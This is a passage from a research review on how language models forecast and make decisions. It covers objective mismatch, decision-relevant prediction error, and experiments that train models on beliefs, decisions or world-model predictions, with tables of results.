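The best forecaster gave the least useful advice, but the interval for each adviser's effect includes zero, so no single adviser clearly helped. The evidence is stronger for a difference between Opus and Kimi, which was 1.94 points with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54. The interval for the difference between Sol and Kimi just includes zero. Li and colleagues did not adjust these intervals for multiple comparisons.

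Flash-Next had the lowest forecasting score and helped less than Opus and Sol, so forecasting poorly was no advantage either. The gains follow the same order as the scores for hidden facts. This is only a hint, because with four advisers a given column would match by chance one time in 24, and there are three columns.

In a longer test, Flash-Next played 76 games from turn 60 to turn 210. Its average score was 157.5 without advice, 164.0 with advice from a second copy of Flash-Next, and 160.8 with advice from Kimi. The standard errors of the two gains were 5.4 and 5.9 points, respectively, so both gains could be due to chance.

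The advisers were more useful for suggesting plans than for predicting which plan would do best. Each of the 36 games had six plans: the original, the one Flash-Next had reviewed alone, and four with advice. Li and colleagues picked the plan with the best results in two of its runs and scored it on the other two, so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate its score. Adding the four advised plans to the options raised the score by 2.36 points (interval 0.80 to 4.19). In a real situation, a player usually can't try out each plan first. When Li and colleagues instead used an adviser's forecasts to pick the plan, none of the four advisers produced a clear gain.

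The models' predictions about the effects of changes help explain this. Most models predicted the direction of an effect correctly more often than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a guess of no effect would have. They changed their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit to the game as after a substantial one. A model can forecast a civilisation's growth well by extending its current trend, even if it has little idea what a new plan would change. But planning depends on the predicted differences between plans, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking.

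In one game, Flash-Next planned to give up two undefended cities because it took a figure of 100% to mean that they would certainly be lost. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing a city if someone attacked it, and that an attack was far from certain. It also suggested spending the remaining gold on another defender. On average, the revised plan kept 3.75 cities instead of 1.75 and scored 22 points more. The advice was good even though Opus had overestimated the original plan's score, forecasting about 155 when it actually scored between 83 and 111.

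The opposite happened in another game. Sol estimated only a 7% chance of losing a city, and no city fell in any run, but it still recommended raising taxes earlier and strengthening defences. Flash-Next adopted even more cautious measures, and the plan scored 8 points lower than the original. Li and colleagues chose both examples after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often.

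### Which errors matter for planning

Researchers ran into this problem before they used language models for planning. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict how a system will move, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. Developers train the network to predict accurately, but they want the planner to choose actions that earn high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues called this difference "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

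One study compared 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for controlling a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from the full range of possible situations had no clear relationship with reward. Planning mostly depends on accurate predictions near the path the planner will follow, while a broad average mostly reflects accuracy in situations the planner never reaches.

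Lambert and colleagues also tried to make a pole-balancing model worse at its task without reducing its accuracy. They adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys proposed remedies, covering 46 papers. The most common approach trains a model to get the values of actions right, even if it gets other details of the future wrong. The survey also notes that a policy trained on a model's predictions can exploit their errors, which is another example of the selection effect.

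A more recent version of the idea measures only the errors that affect a decision. In *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), an agent on a small grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object. The "decision-relevant prediction error" averages the errors in only the first six.

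Wang, Fan and Huang made most of their models by adding noise to the true rules, which let them control where the errors fell. They used the same planner with every model. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model that had errors only in the distractions, and 37% of the time with the model that had errors mainly in the relevant numbers.

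A second task had two possible goals. A coloured marker showed which one was correct, and entering the other ended the attempt with a penalty. On this task, the two measures ranked a pair of models in opposite orders.

| Where the noise was | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker that shows the correct goal | 0.310 | 0.214 | 82% |
| A second marker with no meaning | 0.333 | 0 | 97% |

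The first model has a lower total error but plans worse. In the original task, where neither marker mattered, both models succeeded 97% of the time. So which errors matter depends on the task as well as the model. Forecaster B had the worst Brier score for a similar reason.

Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.84 with decision-relevant error but only −0.25 with total error. The stronger correlation is partly a result of the design, because the planner could read only the relevant numbers and 48 of the models had artificial noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned from data. Of those seven, the model with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, reached the goal only 4% of the time.

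A learned model with small average errors can still mispredict a step that the plan depends on. In one such case, the training data rarely showed the agent picking up a key, and the model predicted that the agent would still have no key after picking one up. The door therefore never opened in the model's simulations, and the planner never reached the goal.

### Simulation as a reminder

The same language model often predicts what each action will do and then rates the actions. Its predictions may then add little to what the ratings would already reflect. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model read a short note about each candidate action and rated the action from 1 to 9. The researchers changed only the notes.

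The first experiment covered 1,590 separate decisions by three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Giving the models notes with the true outcome of each action raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while notes with the model's own predictions changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points.

In one decision, a wrong prediction led Llama 3.1 8B to choose a useless action. The agent was standing at a bin that contained the CD it needed, and without notes the model rated picking up the CD highest, at 7.34. Another option was to go to the bin, which would do nothing because the agent was already there. The model predicted that this move would reveal the CD, which raised the move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47 and made it the top choice.

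Simulation did help over whole games. The next table shows how many of 134 games Qwen3.8-27B completed with each kind of note.

| Note about each action | Games completed |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| The purpose of the action | 86.6% |
| What the agent last saw at the destination | 87.3% |
| The model's prediction | 90.3% |
| The true outcome | 88.8% |
| The model's prediction for a different action | 76.1% |

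Reminding the agent of what it had already seen, without any prediction, brought 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained from simulation. The reminder also reduced returns to places the agent had visited from 39% of its moves between places to 29%. The information was already in the game's history, but the model used it better when it appeared next to the relevant action. This resembles the earlier cases in which a model had what it needed and still chose badly.

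The two-thirds share is a rough figure, since the results with the reminder and with the prediction differ by four games. Some of the predictions were useful. When the agent followed a prediction that the target object would be in a new place, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% of first visits to a place when the agent had no notes.

Gemma 4 31B, the other model in this test, fits the explanation less well. Simulation raised its success from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the reminder added only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Gemma completed 77.6% of games when it took its first choice of action without rating the actions, so simulation only made up for the harm done by the ratings. Chen and Chen simulated only one step ahead and did not test any leading commercial models.

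### When a model buys its forecasts

A much stronger model used forecasts well when they came from outside and had a price. In *Forecast Workflow Bench*, Nagashima (2026) asked models to set capacity for a future day, for either an electricity network or a cycle-hire station. Each unit of unused capacity cost 0.3, and each unit of unmet demand cost between 1 and 2, depending on the time. By the grower's rule, when unmet demand costs 1, an extra unit is worth providing if the chance of needing it is at least 0.3 / (0.3 + 1), or 23%. When unmet demand costs 2, the threshold falls to 13%.

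The models could use simple forecasts for free or buy better ones from specialised forecasting programs. A shared tool turned each forecast into a capacity plan, so the models mainly had to decide which forecast to use and whether it was worth buying. The score gave equal weight to the quality of the plan and the share of the forecast budget spent, and lower scores were better. The table covers 1,251 cases.

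| Who decided | Budget spent | Cost of the plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5% | 0.304 | 0.396 |
| Free rule: past demand at the same hour | 0% | 0.317 | 0.515 |
| Fixed rule: always buy from Chronos-2 | 96% | 0.305 | 0.865 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning | 1% | 0.365 | 1.046 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2.5% | 0.516 | 2.641 |

GPT-6 Astra's plans were as good as those from Chronos-2, one of the forecasting programs, at under 3% of the cost. Astra bought only cheap, short-range forecasts, and only in some cases. It beat the best free rule by a statistically clear margin. GPT-5.4 nano spent about the same share of the budget but did far worse, partly because 112 of its plans were invalid. All the smaller open models also did worse than the free rule. In one case, Gemma 4 12B spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day in question, then submitted a free plan.

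Astra also changed its behaviour when the stated goal changed. On 16 cases, Nagashima compared instructions to minimise only the cost of the plan with instructions to count the price of forecasts too. When told to count the price of forecasts, Astra spent 98.5% less on them, and its plans cost only 1.6% more. The models in RiskEval, by contrast, hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty changed.

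Someone who knew the actual demand and picked the best available plan each time would have done better, scoring 0.239. The test covered only 16 dates. When Nagashima repeated 100 cases, Astra came first again, but its lead over the best fixed rule could have been due to chance.

### What a competent agent must be able to predict

Good predictions can go with poor choices, but consistently good choices do require good predictions, at least under certain conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. Write P for the true probability that an action in one situation leads to a particular next situation. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can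 then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. If the agent achieves only half of the best possible success rate, the estimate is within 0.10. Longer goals reduce the error further, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

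In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as having an action work at most 30 times in 100 attempts or having it work more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to be met. An outsider can therefore work out how often the action succeeds by changing the cutoff of 30 and seeing where the agent switches goals. Smolin and Wilder used much the same method to infer an unknown threshold, rather than a success rate, from choices.

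The theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, that the environment has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the formula allows an error of 0.014 for a perfect agent at 101 steps, which is larger than the probability. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of this kind may make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities.

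The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a predictive model does not include a method for choosing actions. A player with a perfect simulator of Diplomacy could still pick orders at random. In the coding task, Claude Opus 5.5 supplied good probabilities but chose less well than the solver that used them. The theorem also guarantees only that an outsider can extract a model from the agent's choices, so the agent may not be able to state that model when asked or use it to compare plans.

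## Training on beliefs, on decisions, or on both

If predicting and choosing are partly separate skills, training a model in one may do little to improve the other. Sun and colleagues, who devised the split of regret into belief loss and optimisation residual, first used it to find where current models go wrong. They then trained the same small model in four ways to test whether training one skill improves the other.

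### Where current models lose

Each problem showed a table of past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, followed by one new case. The model estimated the probability of the outcome in the new case. In separate conversations, it chose an action under nine pairs of costs, which set decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

With one feature or none, the model can find the right probability by counting how often the outcome occurs. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had zero regret on these problems when they reasoned first. Regret appeared with three features and was larger with five. The table gives some of the five-feature results, scaled so that 1 is the largest possible loss.

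| Model | Reasoning | Regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
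| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

With reasoning on, most of the regret was belief loss. With little or no reasoning, the residual was larger than the belief loss for the GPT models and Flash Lite, but not for Claude Sonnet, whose results barely changed with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made choices that contradicted its own probability about 12% of the time, even when the question included that probability. It probably misapplied the costs, though it may also not have used the probability.

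Much of the belief loss in the reasoning models comes from how they read the table. Sun and colleagues generated the data so that the probability depended only on how many features a case had, but they didn't tell the models this. If the new case has two of the five features, 50 rows have the same number of features, but a model that counts only exact matches uses about five of them. When the researchers took the exact-match frequency as the correct answer, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss fell to 0.011 with reasoning and rose to 0.034 without it. Reasoning seems to have led these models to count exact matches carefully, which meant they used too few rows.

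### Four ways to reward a model

For the training experiments, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Write s for the stated probability, q for the true one and M for the largest loss that a wrong action could cause. The three rewards are

Belief reward = 1 − (s − q)²

Decision reward = 1 − regret / M

Alignment reward = 1 − belief-action gap / M

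The gap depends on the model's own stated probability, so a model can earn the full alignment reward by acting sensibly on a probability that is wrong.

Belief training used only the belief reward, and decision training used only the decision reward. Mixed training gave the belief reward on half the examples and the decision reward on the other half. In two-step training, the model first stated a probability and received the belief reward. It then saw the costs, chose an action and received the alignment reward.

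The three forecasters who faced the fruit grower's decision would earn these rewards:

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Action | Belief reward | Decision reward | Alignment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | holds off | 0.998 | 0.978 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | covers | 0.922 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.12 | holds off | 1 | 0.978 | 0.978 |

Belief training would mainly correct B, who already makes the right choice, and would leave C's wrong choice unchanged. Decision training would correct A and C but leave B's bad estimate unchanged.

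The researchers used three tasks. The first was the five-feature problem above. In the second, the model read a short weather description and decided whether to warn of severe hail. The true probabilities came from HailFinder, a network of 56 variables that experts built to forecast severe weather. In the third, the model read artificial clinical notes and decided whether to send a patient for further checks for a respiratory infection.

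Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each method and task, then tested each copy in two formats. In one format, the model stated its probability and chose its action in separate conversations. In the other, it did both in the same conversation, so its stated probability was still in its context when it chose. The table shows changes from the untrained model, so negative numbers are improvements.

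| Task | Training | Belief loss | Regret, separate conversations | Regret, probability in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | Belief | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
| Five features | Decision | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Five features | Mixed | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| Five features | Two-step | −0.046 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Weather | Belief | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Weather | Decision | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
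| Weather | Mixed | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Weather | Two-step | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Clinical | Belief | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Clinical | Decision | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| Clinical | Mixed | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Clinical | Two-step | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

The untrained model already chose better when shown its probability estimate, so the last two columns have different baselines. Comparisons within a column are safer than those between the two.

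### Better probabilities, much the same choices

On the weather task, belief training cut belief loss by 0.125 but cut regret by only 0.024 in separate conversations. Regret depends only on the actions, so if a model's probabilities improve while its actions stay the same, belief loss falls and the residual rises by the same amount. Here the residual rose by 0.101. The model's stated probabilities improved but its choices changed little, so the choices cannot have depended closely on those probabilities.

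When the model could see the probability, its regret on the weather task fell by 0.111, nearly as much as the improvement in belief loss. On the clinical notes, regret fell by 0.037, less than half the improvement in belief loss. Seeing a better probability helped the model but did not ensure that it acted on that probability.

### Better choices, much the same probabilities

Decision training cut regret by 0.184 on the weather task and 0.180 on the clinical notes, more than any other method in separate conversations. Belief loss fell by only 0.020 and 0.035. The reward for an action did not depend on the probability the model would have stated, so the training did not directly reward better probabilities. On the weather task, the trained model's actions agreed with its stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often than before, although the actions were much better.

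Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. The weather and clinical tasks made this easier because one fixed network generated all the cases in each task. The same weather description always implied the same risk, so the model could learn which descriptions called for a warning at which costs. In the five-feature task, every table had its own probabilities, and decision training cut regret by only 0.015, about half as much as belief training did. The researchers did not test this explanation. The model may also have formed better estimates that it did not report.

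### Whether the probability stays in view

Two-step training cut regret on the weather task by 0.122 when the model's stated probability was in the conversation and by 0.008 when it was not. The model was trained to choose only when that probability was present. When it had to choose directly from the evidence, its actions agreed with its stated probabilities 33 percentage points less often than before training.

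Mixed training included practice at choosing directly from the evidence, and it worked in both formats on all three tasks. It is the safer option for a developer who doesn't know how people will put questions to the model.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and describe the results as consistent overall. The results were consistent for decision training and mixed training, but two-step training did little for Llama in either format and raised its regret on the weather task. Belief training also raised regret on that task, by 0.042 with the probability in view and by 0.228 without it. The size of that effect is doubtful because the model answered the same probability question in both formats, so the reported falls in belief loss, 0.053 and 0.466, should have been about the same.

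The improvements carried over to thresholds and options that were not used in training. When the researchers trained Qwen on four of the nine thresholds in the five-feature task, the successful methods did about as well on the other five. On the clinical notes, they added an option to defer the decision, which none of the training had included. Decision training and mixed training still cut Qwen's regret by about 0.12.

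### Learning when to ask and when to answer

Other researchers have trained models on decisions in different tasks. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert for a points penalty. Consulting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the penalty. In one condition, models lost 1.5 points for the delay alone and earned 1 for a correct answer, so even a correct expert answer scored worse than a wrong answer of the model's own. Seven small open models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

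Training three of these models on such choices cut their regret by 59% to 87%. Their accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and their calibration error by at most 0.034. This resembles Sun's result for decision training, but You and colleagues penalised changes to the models' answers during training, which partly explains why accuracy and calibration changed so little.

The trained models also became less consistent in one respect. If the expert's accuracy and the price rise by the same amount, the expected score from consulting stays the same, so the choice should too. Inconsistency across such conditions rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. The models made fewer mistakes that hurt their scores, but they did not learn the exact rule.

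In longer tasks, decision training can bring actions closer to stated beliefs. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained models on puzzles in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. In one puzzle, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it names a cup while two remain possible, it gets a low reward even if the guess is right. Before each action, the agent wrote down which answers were still possible, but the reward did not depend on this list.

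When the evidence was insufficient and their own lists still named several possibilities, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%, although the lists did not become consistently more accurate. On Sun's weather task, by contrast, decision training made the models' actions agree less with their beliefs. The results may differ because Sin's agents wrote down their beliefs in the same reply as the action.

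The training algorithm can also keep the penalties from influencing what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. Scoring is the same as in RiskEval, with penalties of 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. An earlier attempt to train on this reward had produced a model that hardly responded to the target.

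He and colleagues traced the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples several replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight replies are correct and two are wrong, the correct ones get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

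The researchers removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. With these changes, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the stakes, but at the highest target it still answered too often to reach 90% accuracy.

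### Probabilities that move with the payoffs

Payoffs should change what a model does with a probability, but not the probability itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, could adjust their decisions to the payoffs without changing their probabilities. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions. One describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropout is above a decision threshold of 100 / 1,100, or 0.091.

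The researchers first asked for the probability five times without mentioning any payoffs, and took the average. Then, in a new conversation, they added the payoffs and asked for a probability and an action in one reply. This let them measure two errors:

- Belief distortion is the average absolute difference between the probability stated with payoffs and the one stated without them.
- Decision error is the share of actions that contradict the probability in the same reply.

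A model's answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers estimated how much difference this noise alone would produce. To remove it, they subtracted the square of the noise from the square of the measured difference, then took the square root. For example, a measured difference of 0.20 with a noise level of 0.08 leaves √(0.20² − 0.08²), or about 0.18.

When the untrained models had to answer at once, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with the half expected from random choice. The payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise. Letting the models reason first reduced the share of contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, so a large part of the failure came from having to answer without first working through the calculation.

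In RiskEval, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. They compared averages over many questions, where increases and decreases can cancel out. They also compared different penalty sizes, whereas Yamin and colleagues compared prompts that mentioned payoffs with prompts that did not.

### What carried over to new problems

Yamin and colleagues trained each model on worked examples that paired its own average probability with the action that follows from it. They did not use the real outcomes, so the training taught the model to act consistently with its probabilities but gave it no new information about the risks.

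Training reduced the decision error for every model that had to answer immediately. The improvement carried over well to subjects left out of training, where the error for five of the six models was within three percentage points of their error on familiar subjects. It carried over poorly to new kinds of payoff description, where the error was 16% to 43%.

The descriptions differ in where the costs appear. A bet might risk 100 to win 1,000. An insurance policy might cost 100 and cover a loss of 1,100. A worker might choose between a flat fee of 100 and a payment of 1,100 that depends on the event. All three have a threshold of 0.091, but acting needlessly loses the stake in the first, wastes the premium in the second and forgoes the flat fee in the third. A model that has learned to find the costs in insurance problems may not find them in a choice between fees. The models did better when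 training had included a related description, such as a trading contract for a model tested on bets.

Training on written calculations worked best overall. Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made errors in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. But with new kinds of description, three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions had done with step-by-step reasoning. Training may have partly replaced a general method with a narrower one.

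The stability of a model's probabilities depends more on the subject of the case than on how the prompt describes the payoffs, whereas its use of the payoffs depends mainly on that description. For models trained to answer at once, belief distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. A new kind of payoff description raised it by at most 0.02, but a new subject doubled or tripled it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, also trained a model on written calculations. Qwen3.5-9B had to decide whether to act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person, and the prompt stated how accurate predictions were in similar cases. After training, the model chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. Without the accuracy figure, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it could not reliably estimate the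 accuracy itself and did the calculation with a made-up figure.

### When a cost is missing

In real requests, people often leave out one of the costs, and knowing the probability is then not enough to make the decision. To test whether models detect this, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to identify which costs were missing and choose an action only if none were.

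Half of the cases were complete, so always answering that there was enough information would have been right 50% of the time. The untrained models, answering immediately, were right on 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the others.

The models trained to spot missing costs still made poor decisions when both costs were present, contradicting their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of those cases. The researchers therefore combined two trained versions of each model. One checked for missing costs and passed the complete cases to the other, which had been trained only to decide. This combination gave the best overall result for five of the six models, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly.

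### Comparisons that spoil accurate probabilities

Many developers train models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two candidates. Comparisons are easier to collect than true probabilities, but training on comparisons can damage a model's estimates. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an obstacle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned to predict the probabilities of 12 outcomes. On new layouts, its estimate of the total probability of a hazard, such as hitting the obstacle, was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

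The researchers then trained it further on comparisons. A truthful judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. The training used the Bradley–Terry method, which is common in preference training. If w is the winner and l the loser, the model minimises

−log [p(w) / (p(w) + p(l))].

Minimizing this formula gives more probability to outcomes that win more comparisons, but an outcome can also win because it resembles what happened. Suppose a cube reaches its target 80% of the time, falls off the table 20% of the time and never stops halfway. When the cube reaches the target, the judge prefers "stops halfway" to "falls off" because halfway is closer to the target. So "stops halfway" wins 80% of its comparisons with "falls off" even though it never happens. If all pairs are equally common, the formula is lowest when the model gives 66% to reaching the target,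 25% to stopping halfway and 9% to falling off.

In the experiment, the probability the model assigned to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation rose from 0.8% to about 40%. Its most likely outcome was still correct about 94% of the time, so an accuracy test would have shown almost no damage. Adding more comparisons did not help, because they moved the model closer to the formula's optimum. With the same comparisons, another formula that accounted for the judge's rule kept that probability below 1%.

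The effect on decisions was much smaller. The robot could push only if the hazard probability was at most 0.23, a threshold the researchers had chosen for the original model. Wrongly refused pushes rose from 1.7% to about 13% of cases. On a scale where a success counts as 1 and a hazard counts as −3, average utility was 0.103 per decision, compared with 0.134 under the formula that accounted for the judge's rule. A new threshold recovered the lost utility, but choosing it required the true outcomes that comparisons were meant to replace. When Shi and colleagues removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, yet the average loss of utility was below 0.01.

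Post-training also changes the probabilities that chat models state, though its effect differs by developer. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models from before and after post-training for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. The two should add up to 100%. After post-training, the sum was 6 to 16 percentage points lower in all five Qwen models and 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama call a high sum optimism, but a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names would also produce a high sum. The comparison also can't show which part of post-training caused the change.

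### Larger models and open-ended tasks

None of these researchers trained a frontier model; their largest had 30 billion parameters, and most had 12 billion or fewer. Their tasks had a short list of actions, and the payoffs were usually stated or built into the reward. But an agent working on an open-ended project has to find its own options and judge how bad each mistake would be.

Stronger models might respond differently to the same training. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred belief explained most of the decisions of the most capable models they tested. If a model's choices already depend on its beliefs, belief training should improve its decisions more than it improved Qwen3-8B's, and decision training would have less to correct. Researchers have trained a model to forecast news events by rewarding accuracy and a good Brier score, but according to Xu and colleagues, nobody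 has tested whether the model's forecasting skill carries over to betting real money.

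## Training agents to predict what their actions will do

Sun and colleagues needed true probabilities for their belief training, and these are rarely available outside artificial problems. Training data from an agent's own experience is easier to get. Whenever an agent acts in a game or on a website, the environment returns a new observation, such as a changed page or an error message. Developers can train the agent to predict that observation, hoping that it will choose better actions if it can predict their results.

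In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, an action might be "go to sidetable 1", and the next observation might list a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. The simplest training method minimises

Loss = −Σ log p(next observation | history, action),

which teaches the model to give a high probability to what really happened. The same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions. After training, the agent acts as usual and doesn't have to simulate anything first, unlike the planners described earlier. The training can therefore help only by changing how the network chooses.

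### Evidence that it helps

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) started from expert demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposed other actions, and the researchers carried them out and recorded the results. On a flight-booking site, for example, entering an invalid date might bring up an error message. The model first learned to predict the results of both its own actions and the expert's, and then learned to imitate the expert.

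Models also trained to predict what their actions would do did better than copies that spent the same number of training steps on imitation alone, in all 24 combinations of three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and eight environments. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 points, with a median of about 4. On unfamiliar ALFWorld games, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

The imitation-only copy wasn't trained on the alternative actions or their results, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives, without including any results. Its success rate rose from 47.3% to 53.1%, compared with 58.6% for prediction training. This suggests that the results mattered, but the preference training was unstable and collapsed within tens of steps,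 so its reported score comes from before the collapse.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents a method that rewards an agent for correctly predicting what it will observe after an action. A separate program converts the predicted and the real observation into lists of numbers, which are close together if the texts have similar meanings. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. With no reward for completing tasks, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Further training on task success raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for a copy trained on task success alone.

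When the researchers used the same data to train the model on the exact wording of the observations, its success rate fell to 2.8%, so the training method itself had a large effect.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained agents to earn task rewards and, at the same time, to predict the observations that their attempts produced. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 3.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. Llama 3.2 3B went from 4.0% to 62.2% on WebShop, because it had rarely earned a task reward and predicting observations gave it something else to learn from.

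### An audit with wrong targets and coin flips

An agent that learns to predict also gets hundreds of extra rounds of training on text from its environment. If it then acts better, the cause could be its more accurate predictions or some other effect of the training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tried to separate the two by comparing four versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

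- **No training:** the original model.
- **True targets:** the model earned a reward when its prediction was close in meaning to the real next observation, as in the reward-based method above.
- **Mismatched targets:** the reward worked in the same way, but the researchers had shuffled the observations, so each prediction was compared with the result of some other action.
- **Coin-flip rewards:** each prediction earned 1 or 0 at random, whatever it said.

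The three trained versions had the same 20,000 examples, instructions and settings. None received a reward for completing tasks.

The researchers tested them in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. To measure prediction accuracy, another language model judged 1,200 predictions about situations that were not in the training data. To measure success, each version attempted every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@64 is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in 64 attempts. In general, if c of n attempts at a task succeed,

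pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 64 attempts at a task has a pass@1 of 6% on it, a pass@8 of 42% and a pass@64 of 100%. Pass@64 therefore measures the range of tasks an agent can sometimes do, while someone who runs the agent once cares about pass@1.

The table shows ALFWorld results when the prompt listed the actions available at each step. Failed actions are steps on which nothing happened, for example because the command was malformed or impossible. Looping is the share of steps spent repeating a cycle of observations and actions.

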